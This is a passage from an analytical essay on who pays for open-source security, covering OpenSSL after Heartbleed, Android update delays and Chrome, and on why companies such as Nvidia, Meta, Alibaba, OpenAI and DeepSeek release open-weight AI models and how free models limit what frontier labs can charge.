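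*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) used monthly data up to the end of 2019 to test for sudden shifts in OpenSSL's code and development after the Heartbleed vulnerability. Developers had been making about 46 sets of changes a month, and that number rose by about 122. The team deleted old code, cut the number of statements by about 11%, and began to require a review of every change. The number of automated test programs grew from 42 to 152.

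Walden also counted the vulnerabilities that people reported and averaged their severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported per year | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Reports of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL rose more than sevenfold while the project was improving. Of the 91 vulnerabilities found in 2014–2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were in older code that developers had finally begun to check, so the low number before 2014 was a sign of neglect. Low problem counts for AI models call for the same caution, because a developer that runs few tests will also report few problems.

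The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity, because Heartbleed also attracted many new volunteers and Walden had no similar project without extra funding for comparison. He also chose the starting date for his tests of code quality after looking at the data. Still, the fund paid for developers and an outside audit at a project that had previously lacked the staff for basic maintenance, so the money very likely helped.

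OpenSSL (2023) reported that sponsors' contributions varied from year to year and weren't large or stable enough to hire people. Since 2020 the project had earned most of its money from support contracts, through which companies paid for help with their own problems. General maintenance depended on whatever money was left over.

AI has recently made this problem more urgent by finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 that the project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Across all software, the public register of vulnerabilities listed 88,601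 new entries by 29 October 2026, up 125% on a year earlier. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* notes that many of these entries concern free software, whose maintainers are mostly unpaid.

More money for securing free software has followed. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Two months later, IBM (2026) and Red Hat committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to Project Lightwell, a commercial service that checks and repairs free software for businesses. IBM began selling access to a catalogue of over 6,500 repaired packages in July, and by October it had reported fixes for more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries. Security work on free software can therefore attract a lot of money when a company can charge for it, though paying customers may get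 more protection than everyone else.

### Android's missing updates

Google released Android, a phone operating system, in 2008. Manufacturers can use the basic system without paying a licence fee, and Google earns money from advertising when more people search and browse on their phones. Other companies then found it hard to charge manufacturers for an operating system. Manufacturers also had little to set their phones apart, and *Laws of Tech* describes much of the smartphone hardware business as competition for almost no profit.

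Android's security depended on a long chain of companies. When a free project such as OpenSSL fixed a flaw, Google had to add the fix to Android. The manufacturer then adapted the new version to each of its phones, and the network operator often tested it before sending it out. A delay at any stage left phones exposed to a flaw that attackers already knew about.

Thomas and colleagues measured these delays using data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app that recorded the device's Android version every day. They compared these versions with a list of 11 critical vulnerabilities that affected all makes of Android phone. They classed a device as insecure if it ran a vulnerable version and had received no update that might contain a fix. They set aside cases in which an update might have fixed the flaw.

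On average, 87.7% of the remaining devices were insecure between July 2011 and July 2015. Devices received only 1.26 updates a year. Some fixes reached manufacturers late because a new OpenSSL release took 120 days on average to appear in a version of Android. Google released a fix in December 2012 for a flaw that let attackers insert their own code into apps, but 25.7% of the phones connecting to Google's app store were still vulnerable in June 2015.

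To compare manufacturers, Thomas and colleagues gave each a score out of ten:

Score = 4f + 3u + 6 ÷ (1 + eᵐ)

Here f is the share of devices free from known critical vulnerabilities, u is the share running the manufacturer's latest version of Android, and m is the average number of vulnerabilities the manufacturer has not yet fixed on any of its devices. The constant e is about 2.718. A manufacturer with every device up to date and no unfixed vulnerabilities would score ten.

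| | Free from known vulnerabilities (f) | Running the latest version (u) | Unfixed on every device (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Nexus devices | 39% | 48% | 0.56 | 5.17 |
| All other devices | 10% | 2% | 0.53 | 2.70 |

Nexus devices and other phones had almost the same number of vulnerabilities that no device had a fix for. They differed mainly in how many devices received the fixes that existed. Google sent updates directly to Nexus devices, whereas other phones usually had to wait for their manufacturers.

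The researchers also found evidence that users weren't the main cause of the delay. Once a new version appeared on one phone of a given model, half of the phones of that model had it within 30 days. But a new version of Android took 350 days to reach half of all devices, so most of the delay came before manufacturers released the update for each model.

Android Authority's *Study finds 87% of Android devices are insecure* (2015) reports that Google partly funded the study. Google had an interest in seeing manufacturers blamed, but the comparison with Nexus devices supports the conclusion. The data also seem reasonably representative. Figures from a large British company and from web traffic in Rwanda fell on either side of the study's figures, and the app's users tended to have slightly newer versions of Android than the public. The study measured exposure to attack, so it doesn't show how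 many people were harmed.

Thomas and colleagues compare the phone market to the used-car market, where sellers know about hidden faults and buyers don't. A manufacturer that spent more on updates couldn't easily prove it to customers, and it had already been paid for the phones it was updating. Microsoft also charged only once for Windows XP, but it kept updating it for more than 12 years. Microsoft had a valuable monopoly to protect and could send the updates itself. A small phone maker had less to lose and couldn't afford years of updates.

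The figures cover Android up to 2015. Google has since introduced monthly security updates and begun sending some fixes directly to phones. Google and Samsung now promise seven years of updates for their leading models. But these improvements took years of public criticism and several changes to Android's design.

### Google's care for Chrome

Chrome, the free browser Google launched in 2008, had much better protection. Google publishes most of Chrome's code. People use the browser to reach Google's search engine, email and advertisements, so a serious flaw would directly threaten the company's main business. Google also controls the updates and installs them automatically on most computers.

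After Heartbleed, Google created its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, for Chrome and Android. It also runs OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds unusual inputs to free programs to find what makes them fail. Sixteen of the OpenSSL vulnerabilities in Walden's study had a record of how they were found. This type of testing found all sixteen, and OSS-Fuzz found nine of them. Google was also the first to find Heartbleed, although the bug had been in OpenSSL for two years by then.

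Google doesn't publish its total spending on Chrome's security, so it's hard to compare with the sums in the other cases. But the company clearly did far more than the law or its customers' contracts required. Competitors also benefited, because they use the same free libraries that Google tests.

### Why some free layers were safer

The cases differ in whether a failure would hurt the company behind the free product, and in who could deliver a fix.

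| Free product | Would a failure hurt its backers' main business? | Who delivered fixes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Yes, because it was part of Windows | Microsoft | Regular fixes, but slow development after 2001 |
| Linux | Yes, for many large sponsors | Developers and companies such as Red Hat | Steady paid development |
| OpenSSL before 2014 | Yes, for its users, but it had no main backer | A few volunteers | One developer without another job |
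| Android before 2015 | Partly | Mostly phone makers | 1.26 updates a year |
| Chrome | Yes | Google | Automatic updates and extensive testing |

A company was most likely to pay for the security of free software when a failure would damage its own profitable product and it could fix the problem itself. Both conditions held for Google with Chrome. With Android, Google gained much of the benefit from cheap phones, but the manufacturers had to pay for most of the updates.

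Having a lot to lose wasn't enough to make companies maintain the free software they relied on. Google, Amazon and many banks depended on OpenSSL before Heartbleed, yet each could hope that somebody else was maintaining it. Chip companies face the same problem over who pays to train free models. Linux partly avoided this problem because companies wanted it to support their own products, and their employees maintained much of the system while adding that support. OpenSSL's customers also paid for features, but that work left the few people who could do it with less time for maintenance.

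These few famous cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest what to look for in a company that publishes a model. An advertising company that uses the model in its own social network has more reason to make it behave well there than to prevent misuse on other people's computers, where the public may not know which model was involved. A company that releases open weights also gives up control over updates, as Google did with most Android phones.

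### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The harm from a software flaw usually has limits. Thieves used the Heartbleed flaw to take the records of 4.5 million patients from an American hospital company, but the most popular websites installed the fix within two days, and people could change their passwords. A highly capable AI model, however, could help someone attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon. Many of the victims might never have used AI, and some of the damage would be permanent.

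Software companies also tended to pay for security after a disaster. The industry created its fund for free software 17 days after Heartbleed became public, although OpenSSL had been short of money for years. Learning this way was tolerable because society recovered from the failure. Setting AI safety budgets the same way would be dangerous if the first serious failure could kill large numbers of people.

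Fixes also work differently in ordinary software and AI models. Heartbleed was a mistake that programmers could remove without making OpenSSL less useful. An AI model's ability to find security flaws helps both the people who repair software and those who attack it, and a developer can't delete that ability without changing the rest of the model. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, anyone can keep using their copy of the old one. People who misuse the model have good reason to do so, unlike the many Android owners who wanted updates and couldn't get them.

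Outsiders can also do less to repair a model than they could to repair OpenSSL. Programmers could read OpenSSL's code, and two groups started their own improved versions soon after Heartbleed. Four full-time developers were enough to transform the original project. If volunteers find a deep problem in a model as large as Llama 3.1-405B, they can't afford to retrain it from scratch. They can adjust a published model much more cheaply with further training, but other people can use the same methods to remove its safeguards.

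A loss of margin could weaken a model seller sooner than it weakened Netscape. Netscape could keep improving an existing browser after its licence income fell, while a model seller has to train expensive new models every few months to stay ahead. But free models still cost money to run, so model sellers can charge something even when a free model is just as good. Netscape found that almost impossible once Microsoft's browser had caught up.

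## Which AI companies give models away to sell something else?

How a company makes money is a good first guide to whether it will publish models. Axios applies this idea to the dispute over open weights, in which infrastructure companies support them and the leading labs are more sceptical. Income alone doesn't establish a motive, because a company can have several reasons for the same release.

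If a company gives models away to sell something else, we should expect it to release models good enough to replace paid ones, let anyone run them, and keep releasing them as they improve. This explanation is less likely if the company charges others to host its free model, keeps its best models closed, or has no other product that would benefit.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models

In the fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia earned about 90% of its $216 billion revenue from data-centre equipment, according to its *Annual Review* (2026). It has published language models under the Nemotron name since November 2023. Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* lists the releases, some of which were versions of Meta's Llama that Nvidia had trained further. The programme grew quickly in 2025 and had more than 500 technical staff by January 2026.

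Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family began in December 2025 with Nano, a small model with 31.6 billion parameters. Ultra, which has 550 billion, came out on 4 June 2026, according to its model card (Nvidia, 2026). *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Ultra was then the highest-scoring American open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Companies that host Ultra charged a median of $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.60 per million written. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that the first Nemotron 4 model would follow in early 2027.

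Along with the weights, Nvidia publishes its training code and all the training data it legally can. Other developers can use the code and data to train their own models. Publishing the data exposes Nvidia to some legal risk, and the weights alone would be enough if it only wanted to offer a free substitute for paid models.

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president who helps lead Nemotron, gave two reasons for the project in the Interconnects interview. First, Nvidia has to decide years ahead which kinds of calculation its chips should speed up, and it learns this by training models itself, because its customers spend a lot of money finding out what works and keep the results secret. Second, Nvidia expects to sell more whenever more people build with AI. Catanzaro called Nemotron "a business decision" and denied that charity had anything to do with it. Nvidia similarly told investors that open models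 make it easier to start building with AI, which leads developers to generate more tokens and increases demand for computing.

Nvidia trains models to help it design better chips, but it could do that in secret. Publishing the results adds little cost because Nvidia has already paid for the training, but only the hope of a larger market explains why it gives them away. Catanzaro's account is believable because he is so open about the company's self-interest, and it matches what Nvidia publishes.

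Interconnects puts Nvidia's reported spending on open models at $26 billion. The figure seems to come from the company's agreements to rent cloud computing over several years. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* makes that connection, but Nvidia didn't single out open models in its annual report. It put the commitments at $27 billion in January 2026 and said it expected to use them for research and development. Nvidia's open Nemotron models could cost less than this, because other research projects may use the same computers, or more, because the figure leaves out salaries and the company's own machines.

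Nvidia can easily afford it either way. About $7 billion of the commitments fall due in the fiscal year ending in January 2027. Even if all of that went on Nemotron, Nvidia would need roughly $9.4 billion of extra sales to cover it at its latest gross margin of 74.8%, or about 2% of a year's revenue at the most recent quarter's rate.

Nobody has shown that Nemotron increases Nvidia's chip sales. It is most likely to do so among governments and companies that want to run AI on their own premises, because they need both chips and a model they can download. Nvidia's sales to national AI projects more than tripled in fiscal 2026, to over $30 billion. In its results for the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia reported working with the Japanese government on national AI infrastructure and said that leading Japanese companies were building models with Nemotron. But these customers could have used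 Llama or Qwen instead, so some of the sales would have happened anyway.

Nvidia also has good reason not to ruin the labs that sell closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic buy its chips, and AI Productivity puts Nvidia's investment in OpenAI at $30 billion. Catanzaro said closed models were already doing well and open ones needed more support.

Free models could also reduce Nvidia's sales if they ran well on cheap hardware. Nvidia partly guards against this by fitting its models to its own products. For example, it offers Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4, a compact number format that its recent chips support. It also sells Nvidia AI Enterprise, software for adapting and running models. Both help Nvidia keep more of the demand that its free models create.

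### Meta's changes of course

Meta got about 98% of its revenue from advertising in 2024. It gave researchers the first Llama model in February 2023 and released Llama 2 for commercial use that July. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it, so the free offer excluded only a few giant competitors.

In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model," so releasing Llama wouldn't reduce Meta's revenue as it would a model seller's. He wanted outside developers to improve Llama and make it a standard, and he wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed model as Meta's apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. Meta's strategy is close to a textbook case of commoditizing a complement.

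Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* reports that he suggested Meta would think carefully about what to publish. Meta then changed course several times in 2026.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Published under a permissive licence |
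| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at release |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published with commercial conditions |

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group Zuckerberg assembled at great expense to catch up with competitors. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed release as a break with the company's earlier strategy. The Llama models had a middling reception, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. The Next Web (2026) also reported that Meta presented the closed release as temporary.

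Meta also began to compete with companies that sell models, offering outside developers access to its own through the Meta Model API. Fortune (2026) quoted Zuckerberg in July as promising capable models "at very low cost", though Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding test.

On 10 August Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that AI would be safest if many people had it, because competing interests would keep one another in check, and that a few labs that kept powerful models to themselves would have too much control. He also wanted American open models to lead the world. PPC Land pointed out that the 6,500-word essay never mentions advertising. That omission is weak evidence of a hidden motive, since Zuckerberg had openly set out the commercial case in 2024.

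Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day. The model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer, and it came with a permissive licence (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Meta also pledged to publish a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). When Muse Spark 1.3 appeared in September, Meta had not decided whether to publish that model (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

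Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, just over nine weeks after the pledge. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters and names seven companies that offered it to customers at launch. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the model was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. By then Meta had two stronger closed models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

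The licence is much stricter than Llama 2's in one respect. A company whose whole business makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to put the model in a product. That threshold affects a great many companies, including large cloud providers, while Llama 2's affected only a handful. Smaller companies can use the model in products for free but must display the words "Built with Muse". The licence also permits internal research and applications.

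Lambert notes that other open-model developers use similar thresholds to get a share of revenue from companies that host their models. If Meta does the same, it will earn money from the model itself. A company that only wanted models to be as cheap as possible would let Amazon and Microsoft host its model without conditions, because competition between them would lower the price. Meta may have other reasons for the rule, such as keeping large competitors from using its work for free. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, so the rule could have little practical effect.

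The licence is also in tension with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he defended distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later Meta applied its licence conditions to Muse Spark Open's outputs as well, leaving developers unsure whether they can safely train other models on them.

Meta's reversals suggest that its incentive to publish a model depends on how valuable that model is to Meta. Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Publishing the newest model would give up that lead. Meta loses much less by giving away an older one, especially when free alternatives exist. According to Lambert, Muse Spark Open was weaker than the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so Meta would have struggled to charge much for it.

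The role of models in Meta's business has also changed. When Llama came out, a language model was an addition to a social network people already used. Zuckerberg now wants to give everyone a personal AI agent, with free versions for billions of people and an auction in which others pay for more computing. If people come to Meta mainly for the agent, the model is part of the main product and the company has less reason to let competitors copy it. Chen and Nalebuff's theory supports this, because it predicts that a company that owns both a main product and an optional addition will give the addition away only while it is worth relatively little.

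This explanation doesn't fit every step Meta has taken. Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed even though the model was behind its competitors and Meta had little income from models to protect. Zuckerberg says the new lab had to get up and running before Meta could resume open releases. The disappointing reception of Llama and the change of staff probably mattered too. The explanation will get a clearer test if Meta has to decide whether to publish a model that leads the field.

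### Many model builders or one free model

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks Nvidia and Meta are both commoditizing their complements, or driving down the price of products used with their own, but in different ways. He writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Nvidia wants to help everyone produce their own tokens, while Meta is flooding the market with them.

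Nvidia gains most when many companies train and run models, because each of them needs chips. It benefits even if they never use its free Nemotron models and only borrow a dataset or a training method. Its customers already include Reflection, a young American company that announced its own open model in October 2026. If open training methods lead enough new companies to build models, Nvidia can push down the price of models and still sell plenty of chips for training.

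Meta only needs to give away a finished model that people can use instead of paying Anthropic or OpenAI. It doesn't need anyone else to be able to train one, and what it publishes reflects this. Users can download and alter Muse Glimmer, but they don't get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Meta also prepared Muse Spark Open to run on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. As a very large buyer of chips, it has no reason to favour one supplier.

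Meta's approach could hurt model sellers suddenly. Before the October release, Lambert predicted that publishing Muse Spark 1.2 would seriously slow Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth. But Meta can stop at any time, as it did in April. An old model can remain useful, and many companies still use Llama 3 in systems they built years ago, but it competes less and less with the newest paid models. Nvidia's method works more slowly and might last longer, because other developers can continue the work from a published recipe.

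Lambert himself doubts that it will succeed. Training is becoming more complicated, and fewer developers publish base models, which haven't gone through the final stages of training and are the easiest for others to adapt. Most people who adapt open models now change only the last part of training. He thinks the most likely outcome is that open models specialise in cheap, repetitive business tasks while closed ones keep the most valuable work. He also expects open developers to depend increasingly on funding from Nvidia, which will continue only if the company sees a return within a few years.

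His distinction works better as a description of Nvidia's and Meta's actions than as proof of their motives. Catanzaro has confirmed most of the account of Nvidia. Zuckerberg has never said that Meta publishes models to hurt Anthropic or OpenAI, though his essay criticises labs that build mainly for companies and governments.

### Alibaba's Qwen and its cloud business

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, also runs China's largest cloud business. It published its first Qwen model in August 2023 and had released more than 300 by September 2025, when it said they had been downloaded over 600 million times. Most of the main Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and host them without paying. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so it will have a lot of computing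 power to rent out.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google likewise gave away a phone operating system to make money from other products. But Google can show advertisements on almost any Android phone, while Alibaba earns cloud income only when a customer runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud. A Texas company that runs Qwen on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon. Because Alibaba's cloud is strongest in China, many foreign downloads of Qwen probably help the company's reputation but don't bring in revenue.

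Alibaba also keeps some of its best models closed. It released Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, in September 2025 and offered it only through its own services. Chen and Nalebuff's theory would predict this from a company that owns both products. The smaller models attract developers, some of whom later pay for the larger one, usually on the same cloud.

Alibaba also profits from other labs' free models. It disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot AI, and its customers can run Moonshot's models on its cloud. This may be one reason its shares barely moved when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The explanation therefore fits Alibaba well inside China and less well abroad.

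### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI earns most of its money from subscriptions and access fees, but on 5 August 2025 it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a good laptop. OpenAI kept the training data private.

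OpenAI said it wanted to help organisations that must keep data on their own computers or can't afford large bills, and to encourage developers around the world to build on American models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. DeepSeek's success may well have hastened the decision.

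OpenAI gave away a model of a quality at which it could afford to lose sales. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of the company's cheaper paid models at the time. Two days after giving it away, OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. Customers who needed the best results still had to pay, while rivals that sold small, cheap models had to compete with a free one from a famous lab.

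Commoditizing a complement explains little of OpenAI's decision to release the two gpt-oss models, because OpenAI had no large business in another layer that would gain. It didn't sell access to the models through its own developer service, so other companies collected the hosting fees. Xu and colleagues' theory of partial openness fits somewhat better, since developers who learn to use gpt-oss might later find it easier to adopt OpenAI's paid models. Reputation and concern about Chinese competition are at least as plausible as motives.

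### Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published some of the strongest open models, but models are their main product, so selling something else doesn't easily explain why they give them away. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name abroad) released GLM-5.3 on 18 August.

Z.ai mainly sells the installation of AI systems on customers' own computers. This work brought in about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to the prospectus for its January 2026 share listing in Hong Kong. Free weights can advertise that service, much as free code advertises Red Hat's support. But Z.ai spent about eight times its revenue on research and development in the same period. Its installation revenue fell far short of paying for the models, and investors covered the difference.

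Reputation is a more general explanation. Many foreign companies hesitate to send confidential data to a service in China, and published weights let them run the model themselves. Even so, Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. A little-known Chinese lab that published nothing would presumably find it even harder to win foreign customers. Publication also lets outsiders check a lab's test results, which helps the lab raise money.

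Giving models away can also help a company recruit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of commerce. He said that engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work and that a company earns respect by sharing its results. He also thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage, so DeepSeek lost little by publishing. Liang could take this view because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the lab. Cheap AI models don't obviously increase a hedge fund's income, so DeepSeek is probably the clearest case of a company that publishes models without a complementary product to sell.

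DeepSeek can still earn money by running its models. In March 2025 it calculated that serving them cost about $87,000 a day in rented chips and would bring in about $562,000 a day if every user paid the full price for R1. Actual income was much lower, because the website and app were free and DeepSeek offered discounts. The calculation also left out research and training. But a lab can publish its model's weights and still make a profit on each paying customer if it runs the model more efficiently than others do.

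A shortage of chips means all these labs lose fewer sales by publishing their models. American export controls limit the chips they can buy. DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling new credit to developers in February 2025 because it had too few servers, and Moonshot stopped taking subscribers after releasing K3. A lab with no spare capacity loses no immediate sales if an American company hosts its model for customers the lab cannot serve, and it can gain if the host pays. Moonshot has sought such payments through revenue-sharing terms for companies that resell access to its models.

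The shortage can't be the whole reason, since a lab could license its model privately to a few large hosts and keep the weights off the internet. Moonshot's terms suggest that it wants payment from everyone who makes serious money from its model. It publishes the weights to gain attention and users, and tries to recover some of the income through the licence. DeepSeek went further and released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, explicitly allowing others to train models on its outputs.

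The Chinese government seems to have encouraged the publishing of AI models, a practice that companies had already chosen for their own reasons. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were all publishing models by the end of 2023, well before the State Council called for support for open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, kept its main models closed until June 2025, and its chief executive had argued publicly that closed models were better. Labs that publish may also hope for government goodwill, contracts or easier access to computing power, and officials have held up DeepSeek as a national success.

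Cheap training would also make it easier to give models away. ABC News reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using distillation to copy abilities from its models. A developer that gets part of a model's ability from a competitor's outputs has less spending to recover. This would explain how a lab could afford to release a model for free, but not why it would choose to.

Moonshot gives its models away more for reputation and because it lacks chips than to sell something else. DeepSeek's choice seems to depend more on its founder's views and money. Both companies could fairly easily stop giving models away if they had enough chips to serve everyone, or if investors began to demand profits.

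### How well the explanation fits each company

The ratings below are judgements about motive, based on what each company sells and how it has behaved.

| Company | Main source of income | What it gives away | Main evidence against | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and data-centre systems | Weights, training code and much of the data | It would train models anyway to design chips | Strong |
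| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | Most Qwen models | Its strongest models are often closed, and foreign users can choose other clouds | Strong in China, moderate abroad |
| Meta | Advertising | Llama, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | It keeps its newest models closed and limits free commercial use | Moderate, and weaker than in 2024 |
| Z.ai | Installing and selling its own models | GLM models | Service income was far below research costs | Weak to moderate |
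| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access fees | Two smaller gpt-oss models | It has no large business in another layer | Weak |
| Moonshot | Subscriptions and access fees | Kimi models | It seeks a share of hosts' revenue | Weak |
| DeepSeek | Access fees, with support from a hedge fund | Its main models, under a very permissive licence | It has no other product that cheap models would help | Very weak |

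## How much do free models lower what frontier labs can charge?

A free model can hurt companies that sell models, whatever its publisher's motive. The size of the effect depends on how well the free model does the customer's work and how much it costs to run.

### The price ceiling

A customer who can use a free model will pay no more for a closed one than the free model costs to run, plus the value of the closed model's better results:

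Price ceiling = cost of running the free model + value of the task × (closed model's success rate − free model's success rate)

Suppose fixing a bug is worth $10 to a software company. A closed model succeeds 90% of the time, while a free one succeeds 75% of the time and costs $0.50 to run. The closed model's higher success rate is worth an extra $1.50 on average, so its maker can charge up to $2.00. If a new free model succeeds 85% of the time at the same running cost, the most the maker can charge drops to $1.00. For a maker that spends $0.80 serving each request, gross margin falls from 60% to 20%, even though its own model is as good as before.

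The price ceiling depends heavily on the value of the task. If the fix is worth $100, the stronger free model lowers the ceiling from $15.50 to $5.50, but the lab still has a gross margin of about 85%. If the fix is worth $1, even the weaker free model holds the ceiling to $0.65, which is below the lab's costs. Free models should therefore take over low-value, routine work first. The lab can also charge more when mistakes are costly. If each failure on the $10 task costs another $20 to put right, the original ceiling rises from $2.00 to $5.00.

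Prices and margins also depend on things other than free models. The table changes some of these, one at a time, in the original $10 example.

| Change | Price ceiling | Serving cost | Gross margin at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $0.80 | 60% |
| The free model improves from 75% to 85% | $1.00 | $0.80 | 20% |
| A rival lab sells a closed model that succeeds 88% of the time for $0.80 | $1.00 | $0.80 | 20% |
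| Computing costs halve for everyone | $1.75 | $0.40 | 77% |
| The lab's own model improves from 90% to 95% | $2.50 | $0.80 | 68% |
| The lab has to rent more expensive computers | $2.00 | $1.00 | 50% |

A closed rival can hurt a frontier lab's business as much as a free model can. Cheaper computing lowers prices but raises margins, so falling prices don't by themselves mean that labs are in financial trouble.

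### How far behind are free models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the capability lag with an index that combines many tests. It has also measured the lag for particular skills, and its *Open-weight models* collects the results. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests, eight of them private, meaning the public can't see the questions.

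| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
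| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities. Developers can tune their models to public questions, and the answers can end up in the training data by accident. A company's own work is more like a private test, so the gap that customers notice may be closer to eight months than four. Distillation probably helps keep the lag short.

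A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open one and counts the months between the two releases. By this method, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60. Similarly, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Moonshot's latest model had taken 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model, yet it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

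The most a frontier lab can charge depends on how much better its model's results are than those of the free models available today. The time lag between closed and free models doesn't measure this gap. If closed models start improving faster, the gap can widen even while free models stay four months behind.

The gap also varies by task. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading US models on cyberattack skills. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the tests measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 put little pressure on the price of this kind of work, even though it was close to the best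 models on many general tests.

A new free model can lower what some customers will pay even when a better free model already exists. Some customers won't use a Chinese model, so the most they will pay for a closed model depends on the best free Western one. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than any Western one before October 2026. Muse Spark Open and Beam, Reflection's first model, then cut the gap between American and Chinese open models roughly in half. In the bug-fixing example, a bank whose best free Western model succeeded 65% of the time would pay up to $3.00 for the closed model. If a new free Western model succeeded 72% of the time, the bank would pay no more than $2.30.

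### What has happened to prices?

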